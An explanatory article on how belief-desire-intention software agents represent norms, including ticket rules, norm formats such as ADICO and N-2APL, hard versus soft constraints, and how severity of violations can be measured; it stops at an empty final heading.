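# Ethical norms and the severity of violating them in belief-desire-intention agents

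## What a belief-desire-intention agent is and why it needs norms

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses what to do using explicit records of its beliefs about the world, its goals (the "desires") and its intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. Programmers have built such agents since the 1980s for jobs where software has to act by itself while its surroundings change, such as air-traffic scheduling and robotics. In this field, a norm is a rule that requires or forbids something under stated conditions and that the agent can break. Examples include "Passengers must have a valid ticket" and an ethical rule against endangering bystanders. Researchers add norms to BDI agents so that the agents can take rules into account before acting and treat injuring a bystander as far more serious than travelling without a ticket.

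"Belief", "desire" and "intention" are technical terms here, and the design does not require the program to have a mind. A belief is an entry that the program treats as true. Rao and Georgeff (1995) point out in *BDI Agents* that it may be stored in a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

### Why three stores

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play their own role in reasoning about what to do and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a logic and a software design, drawing on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first working BDI systems, and its successor dMARS.

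Rao and Georgeff defend the three stores with the example of an airport. A program that schedules landings gets wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to keep a record of what it has learned. That record is its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting as many aircraft as possible through the runway. It may not be able to achieve all of them together.

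An ordinary decision-theoretic program, which picks the action with the best expected result, would be enough for the task as described so far. But the wind can change while the program is calculating or carrying out its choice. Recalculating after every change takes time and risks producing an answer that is already out of date, while ignoring changes risks following a plan that can no longer succeed. Rao and Georgeff's agent therefore stores its chosen course of action, called an intention, and reconsiders it only when something significant happens. In OASIS, their air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, the scheduling agent kept to a landing sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. A shift in the wind alone did not reopen the sequence, although it would have on the classical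 view of decision theory.

### The reasoning cycle

An agent's plans specify what it can do. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, the event that makes the plan relevant; a context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs; and a body of steps. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) find this structure in BDI languages from dMARS onwards. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that in most BDI systems the programmer writes the plans in advance. Such an agent only chooses among them, so it can break a rule only in ways that some plan in its library already allows.

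The agent then runs a loop for as long as it is switched on:

1. **Perceive.** The agent reads its sensors and gets a list of facts that currently hold.
2. **Update beliefs.** It adds new facts to its belief base, the store of logical facts and rules that it currently holds true, and deletes facts that it no longer perceives. Each change creates an event. So does each new goal.
3. **Find applicable plans.** It takes one event, gathers the plans whose trigger matches, and keeps those whose context condition succeeds.
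4. **Select one.** It commits to one of the applicable plans, which thereby becomes an intention or joins an existing one.
5. **Execute a step.** It performs the next action of one intention and goes back to the start.

A step in a plan may itself be a goal. The agent then looks for a plan for that subgoal and puts it on top of the plan that needed it, so an intention is a stack of partly completed plans. Because the agent acts one step at a time, it can take in new information between steps. Details vary between languages (some put perception at the end of the loop), but the agent always chooses which event to handle, which plan to adopt and which intention to advance. Bordini and colleagues follow the language AgentSpeak in assuming that the programmer supplies a function for each of these three choices. Most norms take effect when the agent chooses a plan.

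### Reading a plan

The usual notation puts the trigger first, then a colon and the context condition, then an arrow and the body. The following plan takes an agent to work by train. It adapts a running example from Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, with a context condition about strikes put in for illustration:

```
+!goToWork
   : not strike(trains)
   <- !goto(station); !board(train);
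      !wait(arrived); !disembark.
```

The first line is the trigger, in which `+!` marks the arrival of a new goal, here going to work. The second line is the context condition. The last two lines are the body, which lists four subgoals that the agent pursues in order. Each subgoal has its own plans elsewhere in the library. A programmer would normally write several plans with the same first line. The original example has four, for walking (if the distance is short), sharing a ride, driving (if there is a car) and taking public transport.

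The `not` in the second line means that the agent cannot prove from its belief base that there is a strike. It does not mean that the trains are running. Logicians call this negation as failure. It goes with the closed-world assumption, which artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* defines as being allowed to conclude that a statement is false whenever one cannot derive it. An agent that has heard nothing about strikes will therefore pass the test and set off for the station.

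Many agent languages therefore offer a second, stronger negation for things the agent positively believes to be false. In Jason, a widely used BDI language, the programmer writes it as `~`. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool set out the four combinations, which come to this for the strike:

| Test | Succeeds when |
|---|---|
| `strike(trains)` | the agent can prove that there is a strike |
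| `~strike(trains)` | the agent can prove that there is no strike |
| `not strike(trains)` | the agent cannot prove that there is a strike |
| `not ~strike(trains)` | the agent cannot prove that there is no strike |

The agent is uncertain when both of the last two tests succeed, and the Jason project's documentation recommends using them together to test for uncertainty. It also warns that Jason does not check beliefs for consistency, so a carelessly written program can leave the agent believing both that there is a strike and that there is none. The symbols are not standard across languages. In *Gwendolen*, Dennis and Farwer use the tilde for the weak sense, "doesn't believe", and a different sign for "believes not".

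### The languages

Four languages come up again and again in work on norms.

- **AgentSpeak** is an abstract language that strips PRS down to its bare essentials; most theoretical work on BDI programs refers to it or to something close to it.
- **Jason** is a working platform that implements and extends AgentSpeak, and the plan above is in its notation.
- **Gwendolen** is a BDI language that Dennis and Farwer built for model checking, an automatic search of all the states a program can reach to establish whether a stated property always holds. They did not intend it for everyday programming. The language has changed several times since, and Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, gives an updated definition.
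- **2APL** belongs to a separate family of logic-based languages; *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* describes the core that it shares with its relative 3APL as beliefs, goals, actions, plans and planning rules. N-2APL is its norm-aware extension.

### What plan selection leaves out

Suppose the agent lives far from work and has no car, and the train plan comes before the ride-sharing plan in its program. The agent has no belief about a strike, so the train plan is applicable and the agent adopts it. It goes to the station, boards the train and gets off at the other end. The plan's body has no step for buying a ticket, and the agent never compares the plan with the rule about tickets during its cycle. It has therefore broken the norm "unknowingly", as Winikoff and colleagues put it.

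The program worked as written. The context condition is a yes-or-no test of whether a plan suits the situation. Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, object that there is no similar way to express how good a plan is, and AgentSpeak leaves open how the agent should choose when several plans pass. A common default is to take whichever comes first in the code, as Gwendolen does unless the programmer overrides it. That order is a poor guide to which plan is most convenient, and a worse guide to which is ethical.

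The omission also distorts choices the agent makes before the breach. Winikoff and colleagues imagine an agent that decides purely on cost. If driving costs something, the agent will prefer the train, because it has no record of the train costing anything. Once it accounts for the ticket, or the fine for not having one, driving may turn out cheaper.

If the rule is written into the context condition, so that the train plan requires `have(ticket)`, the agent will never start that plan without a ticket, even when the train is the only way to reach a hospital. Padgham and Singh describe the same problem in a case that doesn't involve norms. A programmer who wants the agent to take the train for trips under 500 km adds a minimum distance to the plan for flying. If the train is full, the agent then cannot fall back on a flight, because the condition has ruled out a plan that was only second best.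 A rule written as a context condition blocks every plan that breaks it, however minor the violation.

Buying a ticket could instead become a fixed step in the plan. That works as long as complying is always right and the rule never changes. If the rule changes so that children under five travel free, someone has to find and edit every plan that involves a train. An intermediate option is to have the agent revise its own plan library. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys such designs, including one by Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck that removes plans that violate a newly accepted prohibition and generates plans for a newly accepted obligation. This is an improvement because the rule now has a source outside the plans, but the agent still can't decide to break the rule in a particular case.

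Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, distinguish norms as hard constraints, which the agent must obey, from norms as soft constraints, which it may break but at the risk of a penalty. Hard constraints guarantee compliance, and a designer will want that for some rules. But Shams and colleagues argue that an agent may be better off violating a norm when obeying it would prevent the agent from achieving an important goal or complying with a more important norm. In their example, a software agent proposes plans to the people in charge of an earthquake response, who want to run a hospital, which needs water, and to set up a camp for survivors. One norm obliges them to stop distributing water for a time once someone detects poison in it. Another forbids building a shelter too soon after a shock.

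The case for soft constraints seems strongest where norms collide. If every available plan breaks some rule, an agent with hard constraints has no applicable plan. In Jason, the goal then fails, and unless the programmer has provided a plan for that failure, or for the failure of a larger goal that depends on it, the agent discards the whole intention and prints a warning. After an earthquake, doing nothing may be the worst violation available, though in other situations it is sometimes the safest response. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) presumably have such situations in mind when they write, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, that an autonomous system will inevitably have to make complex ethical decisions and choose whether to obey a rule.

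### What the agent has to represent

To choose this way, the agent needs to know what the norm says, how bad violating it would be, and whether it applies now. An ordinary plan library has no way to represent these facts.

The content of a norm is the easiest part to write down, because it is an obligation or a prohibition together with the action or state it concerns. Even so, BDI agents handle some prohibitions badly. An agent can check a rule against boarding a train without a ticket at the moment of boarding, because the rule concerns an action. But if the rule is against *being* on a train without a ticket, it concerns a state, and the agent must work out in advance which plans lead there. Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead. They suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state, which they concede is not the same thing in theory but often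 works.

The severity of a violation, meaning how bad it is, determines whether the agent should give up a goal to follow a norm, and which norm it should set aside when two conflict. A violation by the commuter leads to a fine and some embarrassment, while one by the earthquake team may poison a patient.

The standard design can't easily represent severity or doubt, and Rao and Georgeff's derivation of their logic helps to explain why. They begin with a decision tree that has probabilities on uncertain events and payoffs on outcomes. Rao and Georgeff then reduce both to 0 or 1 because designers often lack good estimates of either, so the agent either believes a proposition or does not, and either desires it or does not. This simplification made it possible to reason about BDI agents without those estimates, but it also removed the two scales that could have recorded that a violation is grave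 or that a norm probably applies.

The closed-world assumption is most likely to mislead an agent about whether a norm currently applies. In one version of their example, Winikoff and colleagues define a paying passenger as anyone aged 5 to 64, and anyone 65 or over who is travelling at peak hours. The agent treats the ticket norm as inapplicable whenever the test `not passenger` succeeds. If the agent has no belief about the traveller's age, it cannot prove that the traveller is a paying passenger, so the test succeeds. The program then prints that the norm does not apply, and the agent boards without a ticket.

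## What a norm contains and where the agent keeps it

The full rule that the commuter broke is that a passenger using public transport must have a valid ticket or else pay a fine. A person can act on that sentence as it stands, but a program needs it divided into fields. Researchers have divided it in different ways, each of which leaves something out.

### The ticket norm in three formats

The ADICO format comes from political science. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, devised a syntax for the rules, norms and shared strategies that shape how people behave in groups, and the letters of the name stand for its five parts. Winikoff and colleagues write the ticket norm in it roughly like this:

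```
Attributes:  a person who is a passenger of public transport
Deontic:     must
aIm:         have a valid ticket
Condition:   when riding public transport
Or else:     pay a fine
```

The deontic part marks the norm as a requirement ("must"), a prohibition ("must not") or a permission ("may"). The norm applies when the attributes and the condition both hold. The aim can be an action or a state of affairs, and the ticket norm is ambiguous between the two. "Have a valid ticket" describes a state, but Winikoff and colleagues treat the aim as the action of buying a ticket when they turn the norm into plans. A commuter with a monthly pass already meets the norm if the aim is the state, but would have to buy an unnecessary ticket if the aim is the action.

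The "or else" part is usually a second norm, since the passenger must pay the fine or else something further happens. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the sequence ends only with a punishment that someone can force on the violator. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), which revises the earlier grammar, makes this nesting explicit by writing the "or else" as a complete statement. It also splits the condition in two. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for encoding such statements, uses the example of a traffic rule that drivers must halt at the stop line on a red light. The red light is an activation condition, which determines when the duty arises, and the place to halt is an execution constraint, which limits how to carry it out. Neither version of the grammar has a separate field for a deadline.

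N-2APL, the norm-aware agent language, has one. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write an obligation as ⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩. If condition c holds in the environment, agent ι must bring about a state that satisfies o before deadline d, and otherwise the organisation that issued the norm imposes sanction s. In their example, a reviewer for a conference must return a review before the organisers notify authors, or go on a blacklist. The ticket norm might become:

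```
⟨ atStation(a) & passenger(a),  O(a, ticket(a)),  boarding,  fined(a) ⟩
```

Because the norm has a deadline, its condition must settle when the duty arises, which ADICO left open. If the condition were "riding", the duty would arise only after the train had left, so here it arises at the station, which makes the norm apply to too many people. Alechina and colleagues assume that every deadline corresponds to a clock time, so someone who has come to the platform to meet a friend would need a ticket by 8:15. The condition can't easily exempt her, because it tests the environment and not her intentions. The tuple also treats a ticket as something to obtain once, so an agent that holds one at the deadline has done its duty even if the ticket expires halfway through the journey.

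The n-BDI architecture, which Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, built for agents that are unsure of their surroundings, has seven fields: ⟨D, C, T, A, E, S, R⟩. D marks an obligation or a prohibition. C is the goal or action that the norm controls (in ADICO, C is the condition). T is the role that the norm addresses, A the activation condition, E the expiration condition, S the sanction and R a reward for compliance. Their own norm tells firefighters to abort a rescue once it becomes risky, and it expires when the fire is out. For the commuter:

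```
⟨ O,  ticket(J),  passenger,  riding(J),  arrived(J),  fined(J),  – ⟩
```

J stands for any journey, so a single norm covers every trip. The duty lasts from departure to arrival, which suits a ticket that has to stay valid. But the tuple has an expiry condition and no separate deadline, so it leaves open whether a passenger may board first and then buy a ticket from the conductor. It also cannot express permission, since Criado and colleagues treat everything as permitted unless a norm forbids it. The firefighters' norm leaves both S and R empty, which shows that the format can record a duty that nobody enforces.

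No format here has a field for how wrong a violation is, as distinct from the penalty for it, or for how sure the agent is that the norm applies. Shams and colleagues come closer by including a numerical penalty in their tuple. Their rule about shelters is ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩. After detecting a shock, the agent may not build a shelter for 3 units of time, or it incurs a penalty of 5. The format is precise about the penalty, but it requires both the trigger and the target to be actions. The ticket norm would have to require anyone who performs the action of entering the station to then perform the action of buying a ticket.

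### Forbidding a state

Suppose the railway words the rule as a prohibition instead: no passenger may be on a train without a valid ticket. ADICO and n-BDI can both express this. N-2APL can too, using a matching tuple with F in place of O. Under that tuple, the agent incurs the sanction every time it breaks the rule, whereas it incurs the sanction for a missed obligation only once. The prohibition is harder to apply when the agent chooses a plan, because an ordinary BDI agent does not look ahead to the states that a plan leads to.

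Alechina and colleagues give the agent limited foresight by having the programmer list the results of each action that affects the outside world. A function effects(π) collects the results of all such actions in plan π, and the plan violates a prohibition on p exactly when p is in that collection. This check takes little computation and works well for a state that an action always produces. Boarding, however, leads to riding without a ticket only if the passenger has no ticket at the time. If the programmer lists `ticketless` as a result of boarding, the check flags even a plan that buys a ticket first, and if the programmer leaves it out, the check misses all fare dodging.

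Winikoff and colleagues' workaround, which forbids the act of boarding without a ticket, handles both of these cases. It fails when a two-hour ticket expires on a delayed train, because the passenger enters the forbidden state without doing anything, and no test on her actions would catch it. Whether she has broken the norm depends on its exact wording. Alechina and colleagues forbid an agent to *establish* a state, and she arguably did not establish this one. An inspector who fines everyone without a valid ticket is enforcing a stricter norm, and an agent that wanted to respect it would have to estimate the journey's length before boarding.

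As a remedy, Winikoff and colleagues suggest that future work either add look-ahead planning to the agent or generate summaries of what each action changes and pass them up to the plans that contain the action. Shams and colleagues already have much of what look-ahead planning needs. Their planner assembles whole plans from actions with stated preconditions and results, so it works out the states that a plan passes through. However, their norms refer only to actions, so they don't use the information about states.

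### Beliefs, events and goals

Once someone has written the norm down, the agent has to store it, and the place determines when in the reasoning cycle it takes effect. Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000), in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, regard norms as a form of belief. Norms change, and an agent may have an incomplete or mistaken idea of them, much as it may of the wind over an airport. (They use the word more narrowly than most of this field. For them a norm benefits the group and carries no direct punishment, while a rule with a penalty is an "obligation". Crawford and Ostrom draw a similar line and would call the ticket requirement a "rule".)

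Plans respond to events, so a stored belief is not enough to trigger them. Dignum and colleagues therefore have the agent post a "deontic event" whenever the condition of a norm or obligation becomes true. The event might trigger a plan to buy the ticket or a plan to evade the duty, like that of the unscrupulous agent in their paper that leaves the country to escape a burdensome obligation. JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with a model of organisations, also uses events to notify an agent of new obligations, but according to Winikoff and colleagues it provides no mechanism for reasoning about them.

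Dignum and colleagues illustrate the flaw in handling norms one event at a time with an agent named Al. Al has agreed to do one task for his boss, Bob, and another for a co-worker, Chris, but he can't do both. A norm also requires him to tell people when he does not intend to do what he owes them. This norm becomes active only after he has decided to let someone down, and if he then finds that he can't reach that person, it is too late to take this into account. The modified cycle that Dignum and colleagues propose adds such *potential* events before the agent chooses, so Al can compare all eight combinations of actions, from doing Bob's task and telling Chris to doing nothing and telling nobody. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. The same problem arises with the fine for travelling without a ticket. The duty to pay it arises only after the violation, so an agent that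 considers norms only as they become active will not take the fine into account when deciding whether to buy a ticket.

N-2APL turns an obligation into a goal. The organisation determines when the obligation's condition holds and sends the agent the resulting duty, which the agent adopts as a goal with a deadline and a priority that depends on the sanction. The agent's planning mechanism then works on it immediately. A prohibition gives the agent nothing to achieve, so the agent keeps it among its events and checks plans against it. This design is simple, but the agent treats holding a ticket like any other goal, and its only reason to pursue that goal is to avoid the fine. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, prefer to store obligations, norms and desires separately from goals, to model how goals arise from these different sources.

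### Obligations as a fourth attitude

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives obligations their own component, alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent starts with a set containing its observations and adds the conclusions of the rules it applies. A rule is applicable if a is already in the set and the opposite of w is not. The agent applies belief rules until they add nothing more. It then applies one rule from the next component in its order of precedence and returns to the belief rules. It stops when no component has anything left to add.

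An agent observes that it is riding a train. It has an obligation rule, "if riding, then have a ticket", and a desire rule, "if riding, then have no ticket", because it would rather keep its money. If obligations come before desires, the agent adds the ticket, which blocks the desire. Broersen and colleagues call this agent social. They call it selfish if desires come first, in which case it adds the absence of a ticket and the obligation never takes effect. They keep six of the 24 possible orderings of the four components, those in which beliefs come first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs is engaged in wishful thinking.

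Broersen and colleagues thus make violation an ordinary outcome of reasoning. In the simple version, though, the order ranks whole components, so a social agent that wanted to reach a hospital would give that up rather than travel without a ticket, and a selfish agent would break any obligation that conflicted with any of its desires. Personality, in this sense, is a crude substitute for knowing how bad a particular violation is. Criado and colleagues also keep norms in separate stores, one for the norms an agent has recognised and one for those relevant now, but they attach degrees to the entries, which allows finer distinctions.

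### Changing the plan library

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's 2009 method builds the norm into the plans themselves. It requires an AgentSpeak agent that can inspect and alter its own plan library, and it works as follows:

1. The agent accepts a norm, and the norm comes into force.
2. If the norm is an obligation, the agent adds a goal of fulfilling it, together with a plan for doing so.
3. If the norm is a prohibition, the agent looks for plans that would violate it and suppresses them, so that plan selection passes over them.
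4. The usual cycle continues with the altered library.

The obligation to hold a ticket gives the commuter agent a new goal of having a ticket and a plan to buy one. The prohibition on boarding without a ticket leads the agent to suppress its train plan, because that plan includes boarding but no purchase. The agent can still walk, drive or share a ride. If none of these is possible, its goal of getting to work fails.

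The agent never weighs the fine against a lost day's work, because the plan that incurs the fine is ruled out before plan selection, when that comparison would have to take place. The obligation is a little less strict, since the ticket machine may be broken and the agent may end up riding without a ticket, but this is a failure to comply rather than a decision. The agent's only real choice is whether to accept the norm in step 1, and rejecting the ticket rule altogether to make one urgent trip is a poor substitute for breaking it once. In *BDI reasoning with normative considerations*, Meneguzzi, Luck and others later objected that designs of this kind interfere with an agent's reasoning and limit its autonomy more than the norms themselves require.

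Suppressing the plans that violate a norm prevents the agent from choosing them. Winikoff and colleagues also write norms into the plan library, but they give each norm a goal with separate plans for complying with it and violating it. The violating plan stays in the library, so the agent can choose it.

### Whether a machine should be able to break a norm

Some designers would regard the missing option as an advantage. Turilli (2007), in *Ethical protocols design*, asks how an organisation made up of people and machines can act consistently on a single set of ethical principles. Rules about sensitive data may bind a bank's staff, for example, but not the software that copies the same records, and Turilli considers identity theft a result of such gaps. The proposed solution is a hard constraint, and the argument for it runs roughly like this:

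1. The organisation should hold its machines to the principles that bind its people.
2. Nothing physically stops a person from breaking a principle. People can act against it and face the consequences, if there are any.
3. Punishment does not move a machine.
4. The threat of a penalty therefore cannot bind a machine as it binds a person.
5. So the principle has to work before the act, as a precondition without which the machine cannot perform the operation.

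Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) stress the third premise when they summarise the argument in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Turilli works out the fifth step in detail. For each operation, the designer specifies which parties have to take part. Only the copyright holder may take part in an operation that exploits a protected work, and an operation that kills someone gets a precondition that is always false. The equivalent for the commuter is a ticket barrier that won't open. Turilli acknowledges that this constraint is much stronger than the one on people, and therefore wants designers to analyse the principles carefully before building them in.

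The argument is weakest where it moves from the third premise to the fourth. A fine can affect what a program does even if the program doesn't mind being fined. In N-2APL, the programmer supplies a preference relation that ranks sanctions against goals, and the agent avoids a high-priority sanction as reliably as it pursues a high-priority goal. The third premise does support a narrower conclusion, that nobody can rely on penalties to correct a machine whose designer forgot to include them. That is a good reason to use hard constraints where such a mistake would be intolerable, but it does not show that every principle needs one.

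The second premise also doesn't fully explain why people comply. Dignum and colleagues argue that a decent society usually also has a norm of meeting one's obligations, which gives people a reason to buy a ticket even when no inspector is about. They offer this in reply to the view that someone meets an obligation when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the punishment, exceeds the cost of complying. A designer can write the same reason into an agent.

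Like Turilli, Dennis and colleagues want to deal with ethics before the machine acts, but they want soft constraints. Their best example is an emergency in which an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning either way risks damaging the aircraft. Turning left also risks damaging the runway lights, and turning right risks hitting a member of staff who has strayed onto the airfield. Straight ahead, a manned aircraft is crossing the runway. Hard constraints would rule out all three routes, and without brakes, choosing none of them probably amounts to going straight on, which is the worst of the three. Their agent, which uses soft constraints, turns left.

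The example is persuasive for cases where every option is bad. Dennis and colleagues claim little beyond that, since their agent may act unethically only when it has no more ethical choice. The example would not justify skipping the ticket when there is time to buy one.

Dignum and colleagues go further and reject any design in which norms simply filter the agent's goals. Such an agent would obey whenever it could, and they want obedience to be a "motivated 'conscious' decision". For instance, an agent subject to a norm against deleting files should still delete a file that contains a virus, even though it could easily comply. Broersen and colleagues add that an agent whose norms conflict must in any case be able to drop one of them. But an agent with this freedom no longer offers the guarantee of compliance that made hard constraints attractive. If it can decide to ride without a ticket,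 it will do so whenever its programmer has set the penalty for the violation too low.

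## What the severity of a violation measures

Whether a penalty is too low depends on what it is supposed to match. A programmer might want it to match how wrong the act is, how far the agent strays from the rule, what the authorities will do about it, or how much the agent will lose. People call all of these "severity", and an agent that stores one of them in place of another can make bad decisions.

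### Four quantities with one name

Moral gravity is how wrong it is to break a particular norm. Poisoning a patient, for example, is worse than dodging a fare. The extent of a breach is how far the agent departs from what the norm requires, such as how many km/h it drives over the speed limit. The sanction is the penalty that others impose. The loss to the agent's own goals is how much the violation sets the agent back by its own standards, which may be more or less than one would expect from the sanction. For example, the blacklist in N-2APL's conference example is no loss to a late reviewer who never wanted to deal with that conference again.

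The four quantities come apart in simple cases:

| Violation | Moral gravity | Extent of breach | Sanction | Loss to own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing poisoned water when no authority is left to punish it | Very high | Large | None | None at first |
| Forgetting to sign a paid-up travel pass, on a railway that fines this heavily | Very low | Small | Heavy | Depends on the passenger's means |
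| Driving 1 km/h over the limit | Moderate | Tiny | Usually none | None |
| Driving 50 km/h over the limit | Moderate | Large | Heavy, if caught | Perhaps a driving ban |

An agent that considers only sanctions will keep distributing the water, and so will one that considers only its own goals, because the hospital it wants to run needs water. An agent that infers severity from the fine will treat forgetting to sign the pass as a serious wrong, and might abandon an important journey over it. At the moment the two drivers break the limit, they differ only in how far they exceed it, so an agent that assigns each norm a single severity figure has no reason to prefer the smaller excess.

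The faster driver also breaks a graver norm, against endangering people. A designer can therefore represent extent without measuring it, by dividing speeds over the limit into bands and giving each band its own severity. But if the bands change at 30 km/h over the limit, the agent will treat an excess of 29 very differently from one of 31, and an excess of 31 exactly like one of 50. Dennis and colleagues' agent registers only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, lists this among the differences between that agent's design and a driving agent that estimates how bad a crash will be.

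A sanction is an unreliable measure of a violation's severity, even though a fine gives designers a ready-made number. The size of a fine depends partly on how often offenders get caught. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and inspectors check one trip in twenty. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket only if the fine is above €60. If the railway doubles its inspections, a fine of just over €30 is enough, but dodging fares is as wrong as it was before.

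*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) gives a more extreme case, based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent can either play or work, and working produces more food than the agent needs. In winter an agent that played will die unless a worker gives it food. Bench-Capon treats refusing to give food as punishment for playing and concedes that it is "rather draconian". The argument for punishing is that simulations suggest norms collapse when nobody enforces them. On that reasoning, the penalty depends on what will keep agents working, so it is a poor guide to how wrong it is to play. Bench-Capon adds that sanctions should not determine the actions of a deontological agent, which follows moral rules for their own sake. Such an agent needs to record the seriousness of a violation separately from the penalty for it.

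### General concerns and concrete outcomes

An agent has to recognise a violation before a designer can say how severe it is. "Do not harm people" applies everywhere, but a program cannot test it directly. Dennis and colleagues take from moral philosophy a distinction between "formal" concerns, which are general, and "substantive" ones, which specify what would breach a general concern in a particular context. An unmanned aircraft that moves ten metres to the left on the ground may hit someone, while the same move in the air may be harmless.

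Dennis and colleagues list four general concerns for a civilian aircraft. In order from the gravest to the least grave, they are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft itself and not to damage property. The agent stores only concrete versions of these, in the form E(c, φ, i). Here c is the context, which is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing; φ is an observable outcome that breaches a general concern in that context; and i is a rank, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. For the aircraft whose brakes fail before take-off, the ranks are:

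| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| Damage to the agent's own aircraft | 1 |
| Collision with airport hardware, such as runway lights | 2 |
| Collision with people | 3 |
| Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

The concrete list does not follow mechanically from the general one. The top two ranks both seem to come from "do not harm people", presumably because hitting another aircraft could kill everyone on board. The bottom two ranks reverse the general order, in which damaging property is less serious than damaging the aircraft itself. There may be a good reason, since broken runway lights could endanger later flights, but Dennis and colleagues do not give one. A regulator who approved only the general order would be wrong about how this aircraft treats runway lights, so people need to check the concrete list.

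*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* connects the two levels with "constitutive" norms, which state that one thing counts as another in a given context. For example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. A designer can then prohibit stealing once and keep a separate list of what counts as stealing. A designer could also assign a single severity to stealing, but the same figure would then apply to stealing a loaf of bread and stealing a car.

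### What the numbers allow

Whether it makes sense to calculate with the ranks for the brake failure depends on the kind of scale they belong to, even though they look like quantities.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order, so a designer who replaced the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 2, 3 and 10 would be recording the same judgements. An outcome ranked 4 is therefore not twice as bad as one ranked 2, because the new labels would make it five times as bad. Sums of ranks also depend on the labels. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting a person (3), which adds up to 4, the same as going straight on and risking a collision with the manned aircraft. With 10 as the top rank, going straight on becomes much worse than turning right. With 1, 2, 3.5 and 4, which still record the same judgements, turning right becomes the worst choice, with a total of 4.5.

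Even the direction of a ranking is a convention. The program that Dennis and colleagues print for this example reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 to hitting the manned one. Under the rule in their text, the aircraft would fly straight on if it used those ranks.

On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10° because the zero is arbitrary. To put severities on such a scale, a designer has to answer harder questions than which of two violations is worse, such as what chance of committing the graver violation would be as bad as committing the lesser one for certain.

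A ratio scale has a true zero as well, which here means no violation at all. Only then does it make sense to call one violation twice as bad as another. A true zero also matters when an agent multiplies severities by probabilities. Suppose that plan A is certain to cause a violation of severity 2, while plan B has an even chance of causing one of severity 4 and otherwise causes none. The expected severities are equal:

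```
A:  1.0 × 2              =  2
B:  0.5 × 4  +  0.5 × 0  =  2
```

An interval scale permits adding 10 to every figure, including the figure for no violation, and the plans remain equal at 12 each. But programmers usually leave out the term for no violation because they expect it to be zero. Without that term, plan A would score 12 after the shift and plan B only 7, so the agent would prefer plan B merely because the scale's starting point had moved.

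Adding the severities of several violations also requires a true zero, and it assumes that no violation changes the severity of another. That assumption is doubtful when, for example, a second lie only covers up the first.

These requirements partly explain why ranking is appealing. N-2APL's ranking of sanctions against goals needs only an ordinal scale because, as Winikoff and colleagues describe it, no number of lower items outweighs a higher one. The extent of a breach and the size of a fine are often measured on ratio scales, such as km/h and euros, but that does not make them ratio scales of wrongness. Driving 50 km/h over the limit is not fifty times as wrong as driving 1 km/h over, and it might be far more than fifty times as wrong.

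### Where the values come from

In most designs, someone chooses the severity values. Dennis and colleagues developed their aviation scenarios in discussions with two experts, a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, but they present the order of the general concerns as their own proposal, meant to demonstrate the method. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the only support for the ranking is that it seems plausible.

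Bench-Capon looks for a firmer basis for severity in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter (level 1) through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment (level 5). An agent acts selfishly if it puts its own higher-level need before someone else's more basic one. An agent that plays all summer and expects others to feed it acts wrongly because it satisfies a level 5 need at the expense of the worker's harvest feast, which meets a level 3 need. This ranks violations by severity regardless of how much anyone values play. The ranking does not measure amounts, so slight hunger and famine both fall under level 1. Bench-Capon uses the general idea of a hierarchy and does not defend Maslow's particular list.

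Another possibility is to let the people affected choose. Millan Blanquel's car has a screen on which the user picks one of five ethical settings: utilitarian, distributive justice, Kantian, altruist or egoist. Each setting ranks the same eight concerns differently. For instance, the Kantian and altruist settings put people outside the car first, while the egoist setting puts passengers first. The law forbids even an egoist car from sacrificing two or more people to save one. Letting users choose respects their disagreements, but pedestrians have as much at stake as passengers and have no say in the setting.

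#### Estimating harm from crash data

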